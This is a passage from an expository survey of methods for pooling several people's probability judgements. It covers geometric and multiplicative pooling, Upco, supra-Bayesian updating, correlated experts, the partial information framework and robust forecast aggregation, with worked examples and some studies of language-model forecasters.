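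A geometric pool also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. Both give no rain 1/2. If the only possibilities are rain and no rain, the pooled probability of no rain is 50%. If heavy and light rain are separate possibilities, it is about 51.5%, even though both forecasters said 50%.

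The effect grows with the disagreement. If Rodrigo gave heavy rain 49% and light rain 1%, and Stefan gave the reverse, the geometric pool would give no rain 78%. That might be reasonable if Rodrigo had evidence against light rain and Stefan had evidence against heavy rain, since together they would have evidence against both. It makes no sense if they agree on the evidence for rain and are only guessing at its type. A linear pool gives no rain 50% however each of them divides the other 50% between heavy and light rain, because it satisfies eventwise independence.

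Pooling over a more basic quantity can also change the answer. Suppose two people start out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, and one sees 9 heads in 10 tosses while the other sees 5 heads in a different 10. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 83% and 50%. Averaging the log-odds of those probabilities gives 69%. Geometrically pooling their distributions over the coin's bias and then calculating the chance of heads gives 67%, the arithmetic average of the two predictions. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this match is exact whenever the samples are the same size and the common prior is a Beta distribution. Updating on all 20 tosses gives 68%.

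### Can geometric pooling recover someone else's evidence?

Pettigrew and Weisberg examine two arguments for using geometric pooling to benefit from evidence other people have gathered. One, by Baccelli and Stewart, generalises the two-toss example. Two people start with the same prior over the possible sequences of tosses, and each watches different tosses. Seeing a toss rules out some sequences and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The geometric pool therefore gives a sequence nonzero probability only if neither person has ruled it out, and those sequences keep their original relative probabilities. The pool is what one person with the same prior would believe after seeing every toss that either of them saw.

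Pettigrew and Weisberg are not convinced by this argument. Other rules do the same thing, including one that uses the harmonic mean. If the two people had different priors, the geometric pool mixes the priors as well as the evidence, and someone who only wants the other person's evidence may prefer to keep her own prior. The argument also assumes that people tell each other their probabilities for every sequence. The recipient can usually work out from the zeros what the other person saw, so it would be easier to ask.

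More realistically, people share their probabilities for the coin's bias. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. The geometric pool is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, but together they saw 100 heads in 200. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that geometrically pooling two people's beliefs always amounts to updating on half their combined data. Here the pool is centered correctly but too spread out. An arithmetic average does worse, with one peak near 0.3, another near 0.7, and little probability near 0.5, where the full evidence puts the bias.

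This result explains the other argument, from Igor Douven's computer simulations. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's version, 50 simulated agents try to learn a coin's bias over 500 rounds. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once in private, updates, and then pools geometrically with the agents whose opinions are close enough to its own. Some agents update by Bayes's theorem, and others give a bonus to the hypothesis that best fits the data. The groups with the lowest Brier scores were consistently those whose agents gave large bonuses and pooled with others of very different opinions. This seems to support combining geometric pooling with non-Bayesian updating.

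Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that pooling among 50 agents cuts each toss to a fiftieth of its proper strength, and that the bonus roughly makes up for the loss. In groups of five, where the loss is smaller, the agents did best with no bonus. They therefore propose a more exact correction, in which each agent scales up its private data by the size of the group, so that one head counts as 50 heads in a group of 50, and then pools with everyone. The scaling and the pooling cancel out, so the result is the same as if every agent had updated on all the tosses. If all biases are equally likely at the start, no other procedure has a better expected Brier score.

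Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root also recovers all the evidence, but only if the people pool once. Suppose one person tosses heads then tails, the other tosses tails twice, and they pool after each round. Multiplying counts the first two tosses twice, so they end up with the beliefs they would have after 2 heads in 6 tosses, when they had seen 1 in 4. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion of heads at a quarter but gives it the strength of only two tosses. Scaling up works over repeated rounds as long as each person scales up only the new tosses.

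The same correction works in the drug example. Each forecaster would cube the likelihood ratio of her private item, turning 2 into 8, and report odds of 1/4 × 2 × 8 = 4/1, or 80%. The geometric pool would then also be 80%, which is correct. To do this, she must know how many people will be in the pool and which of her evidence is private. If all three also cubed the ratio of the public summary, their reports and the pool would be 94%. The 80% she reports is also not her own credence, which is still 50%. Pettigrew and Weisberg only claim that their method is optimal for forecasts made after pooling, and they acknowledge that it would not be if the agents' accuracy before pooling counted too.

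## Multiplying independent evidence, and why agreement can raise confidence

At the end of the last section, three forecasters each cubed the strength of their private evidence so that a geometric pool would count it in full. This meant they no longer reported their real credences. They can do so if whoever pools the reports multiplies them together and then removes the extra copies of whatever the forecasters share.

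### Dividing out what everyone already believed

Suppose n people start from the same prior odds, and each updates on one private item that is independent of the others given the truth. Each person's odds are then the prior odds times one likelihood ratio. Multiplying the n reports counts every likelihood ratio once, as it should, but counts the prior n times. Dividing by the prior n − 1 times leaves it in once:

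pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

In log-odds, this means adding the reports and subtracting the prior n − 1 times. With more than two possibilities, the same steps apply to the members' probabilities for each possibility, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Dietrich and List call rules of this kind multiplicative pooling and credit this way of handling the prior to a 2010 paper by Dietrich. If only one member has learned anything, the formula returns that member's report, because the other reports all equal the prior and cancel.

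In the drug example, all three forecasters report odds of 1:1, so the product of their odds is also 1:1. Dividing twice by the prior odds of 1:4 (20%) gives 16:1, or 94%. This is too high because the public summary doubled the odds in all three reports, and dividing by the prior still leaves the summary counted three times. Dividing twice by 1:2, the odds everyone held after reading the summary, counts it only once and gives the correct answer of 4:1, or 80%.

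The right divisor is therefore the probability that the shared evidence supports, including any evidence that arrived after the forecasters formed their first opinions. The same three reports of 50% can lead to very different answers:

| Probability divided out | What it assumes about the three reports of 50% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Only the prior is shared, and each private item is favourable | 94% |
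| 33% | The prior and the summary are shared, and each private item is favourable | 80% |
| 50% | Nobody has any private evidence | 50% |
| 67% | Each private item is unfavourable | 20% |

The divisor matters more in a larger group because the formula divides by it n − 1 times. If ten people all report 50% and the shared evidence supports 50%, the pool is 50%. Someone who mistakenly put the shared figure at 45% would get a pool of 86%, and someone who put it at 55% would get 14%.

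*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes three people who meet, share what they know and agree on a probability of 70%. Two of them then collect evidence independently, and each returns with a credence of 80%. The third, who stayed at home, should move to 87%, higher than any credence the group held before.

The formula still gives the wrong answer when only some of the forecasters share a piece of evidence. If two of the three drug forecasters read the same inspection record, the correct answer is 67%, but dividing out 33% gives 80% because it counts the record twice. Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is right in such cases, and they refer to a more complicated recursive rule. In this simple case, pooling in stages is enough. The two who read the same record count as one forecaster at 50%, and combining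 that forecaster with the third gives odds of 2:1, or 67%.

### Why the rule has to multiply

Dietrich and List derive multiplication from a condition they call individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the group to end up with the same probability whether one member learns something privately before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Suppose the forecaster who spoke to the former regulator had not yet done so. She would report 33%, the other two would report 50%, and the multiplicative pool would be 67%. If the group then heard about the conversation, its odds would double from 2:1 to 4:1, giving the same 80% as before. Under arithmetic averaging, the three reports give 44%, which rises to 62% when the group hears about the conversation, but the average is 50% if she has the conversation first.

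They defend the condition, like the externally Bayesian one, as a protection against people who could influence the group's probability by controlling when information arrives. They also prove that only multiplicative rules meet this condition when members may report any probabilities above zero. The proof starts with a group in which every member gives all the possibilities equal probability, with pooled result P₀. Suppose the first member then changes to another report, P₁. A person with a uniform opinion could reach any such report after suitable evidence, and the condition requires the pool to change as if the whole group had received that evidence. The pool therefore becomes P₀ × P₁, rescaled. Repeating the step for each member gives P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ, again rescaled.

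The theorem does not determine P₀. To find it, suppose nobody has private evidence. Every member then reports the prior p, and the pooled probability should also be p. This requires P₀ × pⁿ to be proportional to p, so P₀ must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, which is why the formula above divides by pⁿ⁻¹. If the shared background favours no possibility over another, P₀ is uniform and the rule simply multiplies the reports.

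No rule can satisfy both individualwise Bayesianity and the externally Bayesian condition. When the private items move all three drug forecasters from 33% to 50%, individualwise Bayesianity requires the pooled odds to rise by a factor of 8, while the externally Bayesian condition requires them to rise by a factor of 2, as the last section showed.

When members have different priors, the group needs to average the priors and multiply in the independent evidence. Suppose one forecaster starts from odds of 1:4 and another from 1:1, and each finds a private item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, so they report 33% and 67%. Dietrich and List suggest using the geometric average of the priors as the group prior, which gives 1:2. Applying both private items to that prior gives 2:1, or 67%. In *Disagreement in a Group*, Eder similarly proposes combining people's evidence separately from their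 ways of reasoning from it, and she objects to weighted averaging because it uses only their credences.

### Upco

Easwaran and colleagues consider one person who has a credence of p in a proposition and learns that somebody she trusts has a credence of q. She does not know what his evidence is. Their rule, Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), gives her a new credence of

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

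The formula multiplies the two people's odds. Credences of 40% and 90% are odds of 2 to 3 and 9 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1, or about 86%. With more people, the formula multiplies everyone's odds. As far as Easwaran and colleagues know, the two-person version first appeared in an 1857 article by the mathematician George Boole about the testimony of witnesses.

"Updating on the Credences of Others" presents Upco as a shortcut and Bayes's theorem as the correct standard. To apply the theorem to another person's report, you need to know how probable that report was if the proposition is true and if it is false. People rarely know these probabilities, especially for someone they have just met. Upco gives the same result as Bayes's theorem when the probability of a report of q is proportional to q if the proposition is true and to 1 − q if it is false. For example, someone who rounds to the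 nearest tenth would report 80% with probability 8/55 if the proposition is true and 2/55 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, the same as the odds of 80%.

The reports don't have to follow this exact distribution. If someone is cautious and usually stays close to 50%, a report of 80% is rarer by the same factor whether the proposition is true or false, so that factor cancels in the likelihood ratio. To multiply the evidence from several people, though, their reports must be independent given whether the proposition is true.

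Someone who knows only the prior and hears a calibrated forecaster report q should adopt q, so the report's likelihood ratio must be the odds of q divided by the prior odds. Upco uses the odds of q as the likelihood ratio, which is correct only if the prior is 50%. For yes-or-no questions, Upco is therefore multiplicative pooling with a shared prior of 50%, and a report of 50% leaves the pooled probability unchanged.

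This assumption gives the wrong answer for a fair die. Suppose two people both say that the chance of rolling a six is 1/6. Upco multiplies odds of 1:5 by odds of 1:5, which gives 1:25, or a probability of 1/26. The rule counts each report as evidence against a six, though both people know only that the die is fair. Dividing the product by the shared odds of 1:5 brings the probability back to 1/6.

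Upco also gives 1/6 if the possibilities are the six faces instead of "six" and "not six", because the starting point is then 1/6 for each face. Easwaran and colleagues use a birthday example to show that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who has no idea when Bob was born hears from Alice that it was on 8 or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If the possibilities are only "8 April" and "not 8 April", Alice's 50% counts as no evidence and the listener stays at 1/365. If the possibilities are all 365 days, the listener moves to 50%.

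A longer list helps only when the possibilities on it are equally likely initially. For other cases, Easwaran and colleagues give a variant of Upco for shared background knowledge. Three friends are planning a beach day in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If all three say there is an 80% chance of sun, plain Upco gives 98%. The variant divides by the shared odds of 4:1 twice and returns 80%. If two of the friends had each found independent signs of good weather and said 90%, while the third still said 80%, it would return 95%. The variant is the same formula as Dietrich and List's. A similar correction can remove a known bias. If a basketball fan would give his team a 60% chance even without a good reason, a listener can divide the odds he reports by 3:2 before using them.

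### Two doctors and one dose

Upco's most disputed feature is that it can produce a credence higher than anyone in the group began with. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and use an example from David Christensen. A doctor works out a patient's drug dose and, knowing that she sometimes makes mistakes, is 97% confident in it. An equally qualified colleague independently arrives at the same dose with a credence of 96%. Any average of the two would make the first doctor less confident. Christensen thinks she should become more confident, and Easwaran and colleagues agree.

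Odds of 32.3:1 multiplied by odds of 24:1 give 776:1, so Upco's answer is 99.9%. (The paper prints 0.998, which is slightly too low.) The argument that her credence should rise does not depend on Upco, however:

1. Another person's credence is evidence, and a rational person updates on it by Bayes's theorem.
2. By that theorem, a report raises her credence if, given what she already knows, it was more probable if the dose is right than if it is wrong.
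3. A competent colleague who works independently is more likely to report 96% for this dose if it is right than if it is wrong.
4. So the first doctor's credence should rise above 97%, even though the colleague's figure is lower.

The same reasoning applies to the colleague, whose credence should rise above 96%. If both follow this reasoning, their new credences will be outside the range of their original ones, a result that no averaging rule can produce.

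Elkin and Wheeler reject the conclusion in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*. They defend a Reasonable Range Principle, which says that epistemic peers who resolve a disagreement should not end up outside the range of opinions they expressed. In the example, the colleague is slightly less sure than the first doctor that the dose is right. Elkin and Wheeler think it absurd for the first doctor to conclude from this that an error is less likely than she had believed, unless she thinks her colleague's judgement is biased away from the truth in a way hers is not.

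Much of the dispute is about what counts as a peer. Elkin and Wheeler's peers have the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. Easwaran and colleagues count anyone who has reasoned responsibly, probably from different evidence. When the evidence differs, someone's lower credence can be a reason to raise your own, even if that person isn't biased. Suppose the public summary of a drug supports a credence of 33%. One forecaster, who also has private evidence, reports 50%, and another, whose private evidence is weaker, reports 45%. Because the second report is above 33%, her private evidence must be favourable. Her report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and should raise the first forecaster's credence to 62%.

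How two people's pooled credence compares with their individual ones depends on whether both lie on the same side of the probability that their shared evidence supports. If both are above it, the pooled credence is higher than either. If one is above and the other below, it falls between them. If both are below, it is lower than either, so the doctors' numbers could justify less confidence than either doctor has. Suppose both started from the hospital's standard dose, which is right for 98% of patients, and each then found a different minor reason for doubt. Their credences of 97% and 96% would combine to 94%.

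Elkin and Wheeler have a stronger case when two people use the same evidence. In one of their examples, two people give an 80% and a 90% chance of rain in Riga tomorrow. Upco would give 97%. If both had read the same forecast and interpreted it a little differently, there would be no reason to go above 90%.

The two doctors might also have had the same facts about the patient. If they did the arithmetic separately, their agreement should still raise their confidence, as it would for friends who agreed on their share of the restaurant bill. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that Upco works for the bill because the evidence completely settles the answer and the friends' errors are independent. But agreement cannot rule out an error that both doctors share. If the patient's chart shows the wrong weight, both would calculate the same wrong dose from it. If there is a 1% chance of that, their agreement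 could not raise the probability that the dose is right much above 99%.

Most shared evidence doesn't settle the answer in this way. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists who study the same data, which they know must support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that it supports 60%, so each reports 55%. Their judgements of the data are independent, so Upco should apply to what the data support. Two credences of 75% combine to 90%, which makes the probability of rain 58%. That probability would never exceed 60%, however many meteorologists agreed. Applying Upco directly to their forecasts of rain gives 60% for two meteorologists and 88% for ten.

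### Evidence about a chance

The meteorologists' case is one of several in which people have evidence about how likely an event is but no direct evidence about whether it will happen. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people draw a coin from an urn that contains fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three. They have independent evidence about which kind they drew, and both give heads a 60% chance. Upco combines these credences to 69%, although no coin in the urn has more than a 67% chance of heads. Each person's 60% credence in heads implies a 60% credence that the coin is biased. Upco correctly combines those credences about bias to 69%, which makes the chance of heads about 62% (the paper prints 0.63).

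Neyman's example of a coin with unknown bias, where adding up the two forecasters' evidence gave 4/5 instead of 3/4, works the same way. After seeing one head each, both forecasters have a distribution over the possible biases x that is proportional to x. If they had shared these distributions and multiplied them, the result would have been proportional to x². One person who had seen both heads would have the same distribution, which gives a probability of 3/4 that the next flip is heads.

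This works for any number of flips. A person who begins with every bias equally likely and sees h heads and t tails ends up giving each bias x a probability proportional to xʰ(1 − x)ᵗ, and multiplying two such distributions adds the heads together and the tails together. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Dietrich's 2010 paper with the general result that, for opinions about objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. They also argue that a layperson can sometimes use Upco to resolve a disagreement between experts.

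The result requires people to share their opinions about the chance, not just a single prediction. Suppose two people see different sets of 100 flips of the same coin, each with 70 heads. Both give a 69.6% chance of heads on the next flip. Multiplying their opinions about the coin's bias is equivalent to having seen 140 heads in 200 flips, so the prediction barely changes, to 69.8%. Multiplying the odds of their two predictions instead gives 84%.

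### Peers who are not independent

Upco gives the same result whatever order a person consults her peers in. Easwaran and colleagues show that repeated averaging does not. A person with a credence of 30% who averages first with a peer at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, or at 52.5% if she meets them in the opposite order. Under Upco she reaches 63% either way. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if people also adjust their other beliefs by keeping their conditional probabilities fixed (Jeffrey conditionalization), Upco is the only standard pooling rule under which the order of consulting peers makes no difference.

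However, it matters whether the peers have already talked to each other. Suppose one person has a credence of 80% and two others have 60% each. If she hears both original opinions, Upco takes her to 90%. If the two others talk first and apply Upco themselves, both move to 69%, and hearing from them then takes her to 95%, because she has counted each of their original opinions twice. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each of the two reports to the power of 1/2, which gives 90% again.

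Easwaran and colleagues propose similar weights for peers whose opinions are only partly independent. Someone might judge that five peers carry as much evidence as three independent ones, and give each a weight of 3/5. If all five say 80%, this reduces the odds from 1,024:1 to 64:1. The weights have to come from the person's own judgement. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general. Anyone who models the dependence can instead treat the reports as data, as the next section explains.

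The error from wrongly assuming independence grows quickly with group size. Easwaran and colleagues compare Upco with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about how reliable majority votes are. If ten jurors who are each 80% reliable all judge a claim true, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 would give the same odds, because only the size of the majority matters. The million-to-one odds are correct if the ten jurors are independent, but far too high if they all relied on the same witness.

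## Treating other people's probabilities as data

Supra-Bayesian pooling replaces the fixed formulas described so far with Bayesian updating. A decision-maker starts with her own prior, treats each expert's reported probability as data, and updates on it with Bayes's theorem, as she would on a laboratory reading. Winkler proposed in 1968 treating an expert's opinion much like a sample, and *Forecast combinations* credits the general approach to papers by Morris in 1974 and 1977.

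For this she needs the likelihood ratio of all the reports taken together.

Suppose an investor wants to pool the three drug forecasters' reports. She knows the prior of 20% and what kinds of evidence the forecasters have, but she hasn't seen the evidence itself. A forecaster reports 50% only if the public summary is encouraging and the forecaster's private item is favourable. The probability that all three report 50% is 0.6 × 0.6³, or 13%, if the drug will be approved, and 0.3 × 0.3³, or 0.81%, if it will fail. The likelihood ratio is 16, which raises the odds of approval from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. The investor reaches the right answer without reading the summary because she can infer from the reports that it was encouraging.

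Bayes's theorem also works when the reports are ambiguous. A forecaster reports 22% if the summary is encouraging and her private item is unfavourable, or if the summary is discouraging and her private item is favourable. If all three forecasters report 22%, the evidence behind the reports supports 9% in the first case and 53% in the second. The investor can't tell which case holds, but she gives the first a probability of 74%, so her pooled probability is 20%.

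The decision-maker can also correct for experts who are not calibrated. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), which models experts who may have seen some of the same observations, lets her recalibrate an expert's probability before using it.

### Correlated errors in log-odds

Few decision-makers could give a probability for every combination of reports, so they usually assume a standard distribution. According to *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021), Lindley, French and Winkler all used multivariate normal distributions, which are bell curves in several dimensions with a stated correlation between each pair of experts. A simple version for yes-or-no events goes as follows:

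1. Let x be the distance an expert's log-odds have moved from the prior. A report of 50% from a prior of 20% gives x = 1.39.
2. Assume that x follows a bell curve centred on m if the event is going to happen and on −m if it isn't, with the same variance s² in both cases.
3. Dividing one curve by the other shows that hearing x adds 2mx/s² to the decision-maker's log-odds.
4. If the expert is calibrated, a decision-maker who has heard nobody else should adopt her report. Her log-odds should then rise by exactly x, so s² must equal 2m.
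5. Now suppose there are n such experts, and that, given the truth, any two of their movements have correlation ρ. The sum of the movements is centred on nm or −nm and has variance ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The experts are interchangeable, so the sum contains everything relevant, and step 3 applies to it.

The result is

pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the movements add up in full, which is multiplicative pooling. If ρ is 1, the formula averages them, which is geometric pooling with equal weights. Values of ρ between 0 and 1 give results between these two.

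For the three drug forecasters, a correlation of 0.25 gives 80%. But the actual correlation between their movements is 0.5, because the shared summary accounts for half the variance of each, and this gives 67%. The normal model goes wrong here because in it, close agreement is a sign that most of the movement is shared. Its answer is the same as if three-quarters of the movement came from the summary. The investor knows that a report of 50% can arise only if half the movement came from the summary. A correlation therefore only partly describes how evidence overlaps.

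The weights become unequal when some experts know more than others. If one expert has all of another's evidence, the less-informed expert's report gets no weight. An expert's weight can even be negative if her report mainly helps to identify an error she shares with a better-informed colleague. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) models each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, along with the dependence between experts, and derives a weighted geometric pool that is externally Bayesian. Winkler (1981) warns in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* that the combined result is quite sensitive to the dependence.

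### How many independent experts a group is worth

Correlation also limits how much a group can know. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² plus n(n − 1)ρσ², one term for each expert and one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

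The average of k independent experts has a variance of σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

k is the equivalent number of independent experts. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The log-odds formula also uses k, adding k times the average movement to the prior.

| Correlation between experts | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
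| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and ten provide nearly as much as a hundred. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources whose errors follow a multivariate normal distribution is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. Survey statisticians use the same formula for that number when they sample people from the same household or village. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey design.

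The loss can be large in practice. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States combined predictions from 28 models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the combined forecast achieved an improvement of 34%, compared with the 97% that 28 unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have achieved. Correlation explains much of the gap. The models fell into a few families, and errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95. Most of the models were probably also somewhat biased.

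The ceiling applies only if the decision-maker can't separate the experts' shared evidence from their private evidence. Suppose that, as in the drug case, the shared item is as strong as each private one, so the correlation is 0.5. A hundred experts then hold 101 items in total, two each. A decision-maker who knows what the shared item showed can subtract it from every report, add up what remains, and put the shared item back once. The group then provides as much evidence as 50.5 independent experts, instead of 1.98. This is why someone who knew how a thousand drug forecasters arrived at their reports could settle the question almost for certain.

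### Why the reports alone are not enough

As the last section showed, when three people start from a prior of 20% and each report 50%, the correct pooled probability can be 50%, 80% or 94%, depending on how much of their evidence is shared. A formula that uses nothing beyond the reports and the prior gives the same answer in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two.

Satopää and colleagues show that a long record of past reports can fail to solve the problem. In their example, the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. One forecaster learns only whether the state is one of A and B, and the other learns only whether it is one of A and C. Suppose the event has a probability of 80% in state A, 60% in B, 40% in C and 20% in D. The first forecaster reports 70% or 30%, and the second reports 60% or 40%. When they report 70% and 60%, the state must be A, so the right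 probability is 80%.

If the probabilities in A and D were 20 points higher and those in B and C 20 points lower, the changes would cancel out in every report, because each report averages over two states. Both forecasters would give the same reports, equally often and in the same combinations, and both would still be calibrated. But the correct probability when they say 70% and 60% would be 100%. If the changes went the other way, it would be 60%. We could distinguish these cases only by checking how often the event happens when the two reports are 70% and 60%.

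### Modelling the overlap directly

Any pooling method makes an assumption about how the experts' information overlaps, and Satopää and colleagues' partial information framework makes that assumption explicit. *Combining Overlapping Information* had earlier worked through examples of experts who are dependent because they share information.

The main version of the framework represents all the information about an event as a line of length 1. Tiny pieces of evidence cover the line, some for the event and some against it, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees only the total over her own part of the line, and reports the probability that the whole line's total is positive. Two forecasters share the evidence where their parts overlap.

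In the symmetric case, every forecaster uses the same amount of information, δ, and any two of them share a proportion λ of it. The pooled forecast depends on N/(1 + (N − 1)λ), which is the equivalent number of experts with overlap in place of correlation. Suppose three forecasters each use a fifth of the information that decides an event, and each report 60% from a prior of 50%. The pooled probability is 60% if they share all their information, 66% if they share half, and 86% if they share none. In the last case, multiplying their odds would give only 77%. The model gives a higher figure because the three forecasters together have used 60% of the information that decides the event, leaving less that could reverse the result.

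The length of the line also limits how independent a group can be. Ten forecasters who each use a fifth of it can't all have separate information, so λ must be at least 5/9. Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging forecasts from people who work closely together, and using methods closer to adding up votes for forecasts from people who study separate sources.

They can also estimate δ and λ from the reports on a single event, because better-informed forecasters tend to be further from 50% and forecasters who share more information tend to give similar reports. This method is reasonable on average, but it depends on the model being right. Three identical reports suggest complete overlap, but in the drug case the forecasters' information does not overlap completely.

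### The objection that nobody has the model

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that a supra-Bayesian must form beliefs about what the experts will report, conditional on the truth. Critics object that hardly anyone can do this. With ten possible reports per expert, three experts can produce a thousand combinations and ten experts ten billion, and each combination needs two probabilities. Neyman gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for the same disease. One test may be more likely to give a false positive when another does, and two others may detect different subtypes. If she knew all these relationships, she could calculate the probability of having the disease, but in practice she might not have the data.

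Satopää and colleagues' framework has the same difficulty. Even a complete description of the possible patterns of overlap is known only for groups of up to seven forecasters.

One reply is that choosing a simpler rule doesn't avoid the problem. In the log-odds model, geometric pooling assumes a correlation of 1 and multiplicative pooling assumes a correlation of 0, and few groups are at either extreme. A rough guess can be better than either, and trying a range of guesses shows how much the result depends on them. For the three reports of 50%, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers the pooled probability from 80% to 57%. Kahn shows that the decision-maker doesn't need absolute measures of the experts' accuracy, because their accuracy relative to one another is enough.

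Another reply is that decision-makers can learn the weights from past questions if the same experts have answered many of them. Researchers have tested this on language models, which can easily answer hundreds of questions. For *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected probabilities from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended. A logistic regression, which applies a fitted weight to each model's report, had a lower Brier score than every individual model and classical pool, including the mean and the median. A neural network did about equally well, which suggests that the gain came from the weights and not from more complicated patterns. The fitted weights may be unreliable, though, because some models could have seen the answers to the older questions in training.

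Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, examined 70 language-model forecasters in 16 groups, with the models in each group sharing more than 1,000 questions. In 11 of the groups, combining the forecasts of two weaker models with learned weights matched or beat the group's best single model. Adding more models did not consistently help, as one would expect if their errors were strongly correlated.

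Several studies have tried to measure that correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three companies, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Putting 0.77 into the formula would make the three models worth 1.2 independent ones, but the formula requires the correlation given the truth, which Spiro's figure doesn't measure. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their evidence is independent. Among drugs with an encouraging summary, the three forecasters' private items are independent given the truth, yet their errors by this definition have a correlation of 0.92.

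Other measures do suggest substantial overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each was a close substitute for the other. The test used only 113 questions and had no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

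### What a decision-maker can guarantee without a model

Past questions don't help with a new panel or an unusual event. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky introduced robust forecast aggregation in 2018 for decision-makers who don't know how the experts' evidence is related. They measured a rule by its regret, the amount by which its expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who sees all the evidence and knows its joint distribution with the event. They looked for rules with low worst-case regret. In the drug example, averaging the three forecasters' reports has a regret of 0.012 over all the evidence they might see.

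*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) summarises the results for two experts. If nothing is known about how their evidence is related, the best possible guarantee is a regret of 0.25, which a decision-maker can achieve by ignoring both experts and always saying 50%. The guarantee can't be lower because, in the earlier two-coin example, someone who sees both coins scores 0, while no fixed answer to the experts' two reports of 50% can score better than 0.25.

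Arieli and his colleagues found a rule that guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260 when the experts' evidence is independent given the truth but the prior is unknown, and they proved that no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0225. Their rule is multiplicative pooling with the average of the two reports in place of the unknown prior. For reports of 60% and 80%, it divides the product of their odds by the odds of 70%, which gives 72%. When the two reports match, the rule returns the same probability. Two experts who both moved from 20% to 50% on independent evidence should be pooled at 80%, but the rule gives 50%.

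If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the decision-maker can't tell which is which, the best guarantee is again about 0.0225. The rule that achieves it gives more weight to reports near 0% or 100%.

Chen and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the experts have evidence about a condition that affects the event's probability but doesn't determine whether it happens, such as atmospheric pressure when the event is rain. For this problem, the earlier rules they tested have a worst-case regret above 0.03. A suitably weighted sum of the experts' log-odds keeps it to at most 0.0255, and no rule can keep it below 0.0234.

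Knowing how often each expert gives each probability can help a great deal, because a calibrated expert's average report equals the prior. If the experts' evidence is independent given the truth and settles the event when combined with the right prior, multiplicative pooling needs only that prior and the experts' reports to reduce the regret to zero. If the evidence is unrestricted, the same knowledge doesn't improve the best worst-case guarantee, which is still a regret of 0.25.

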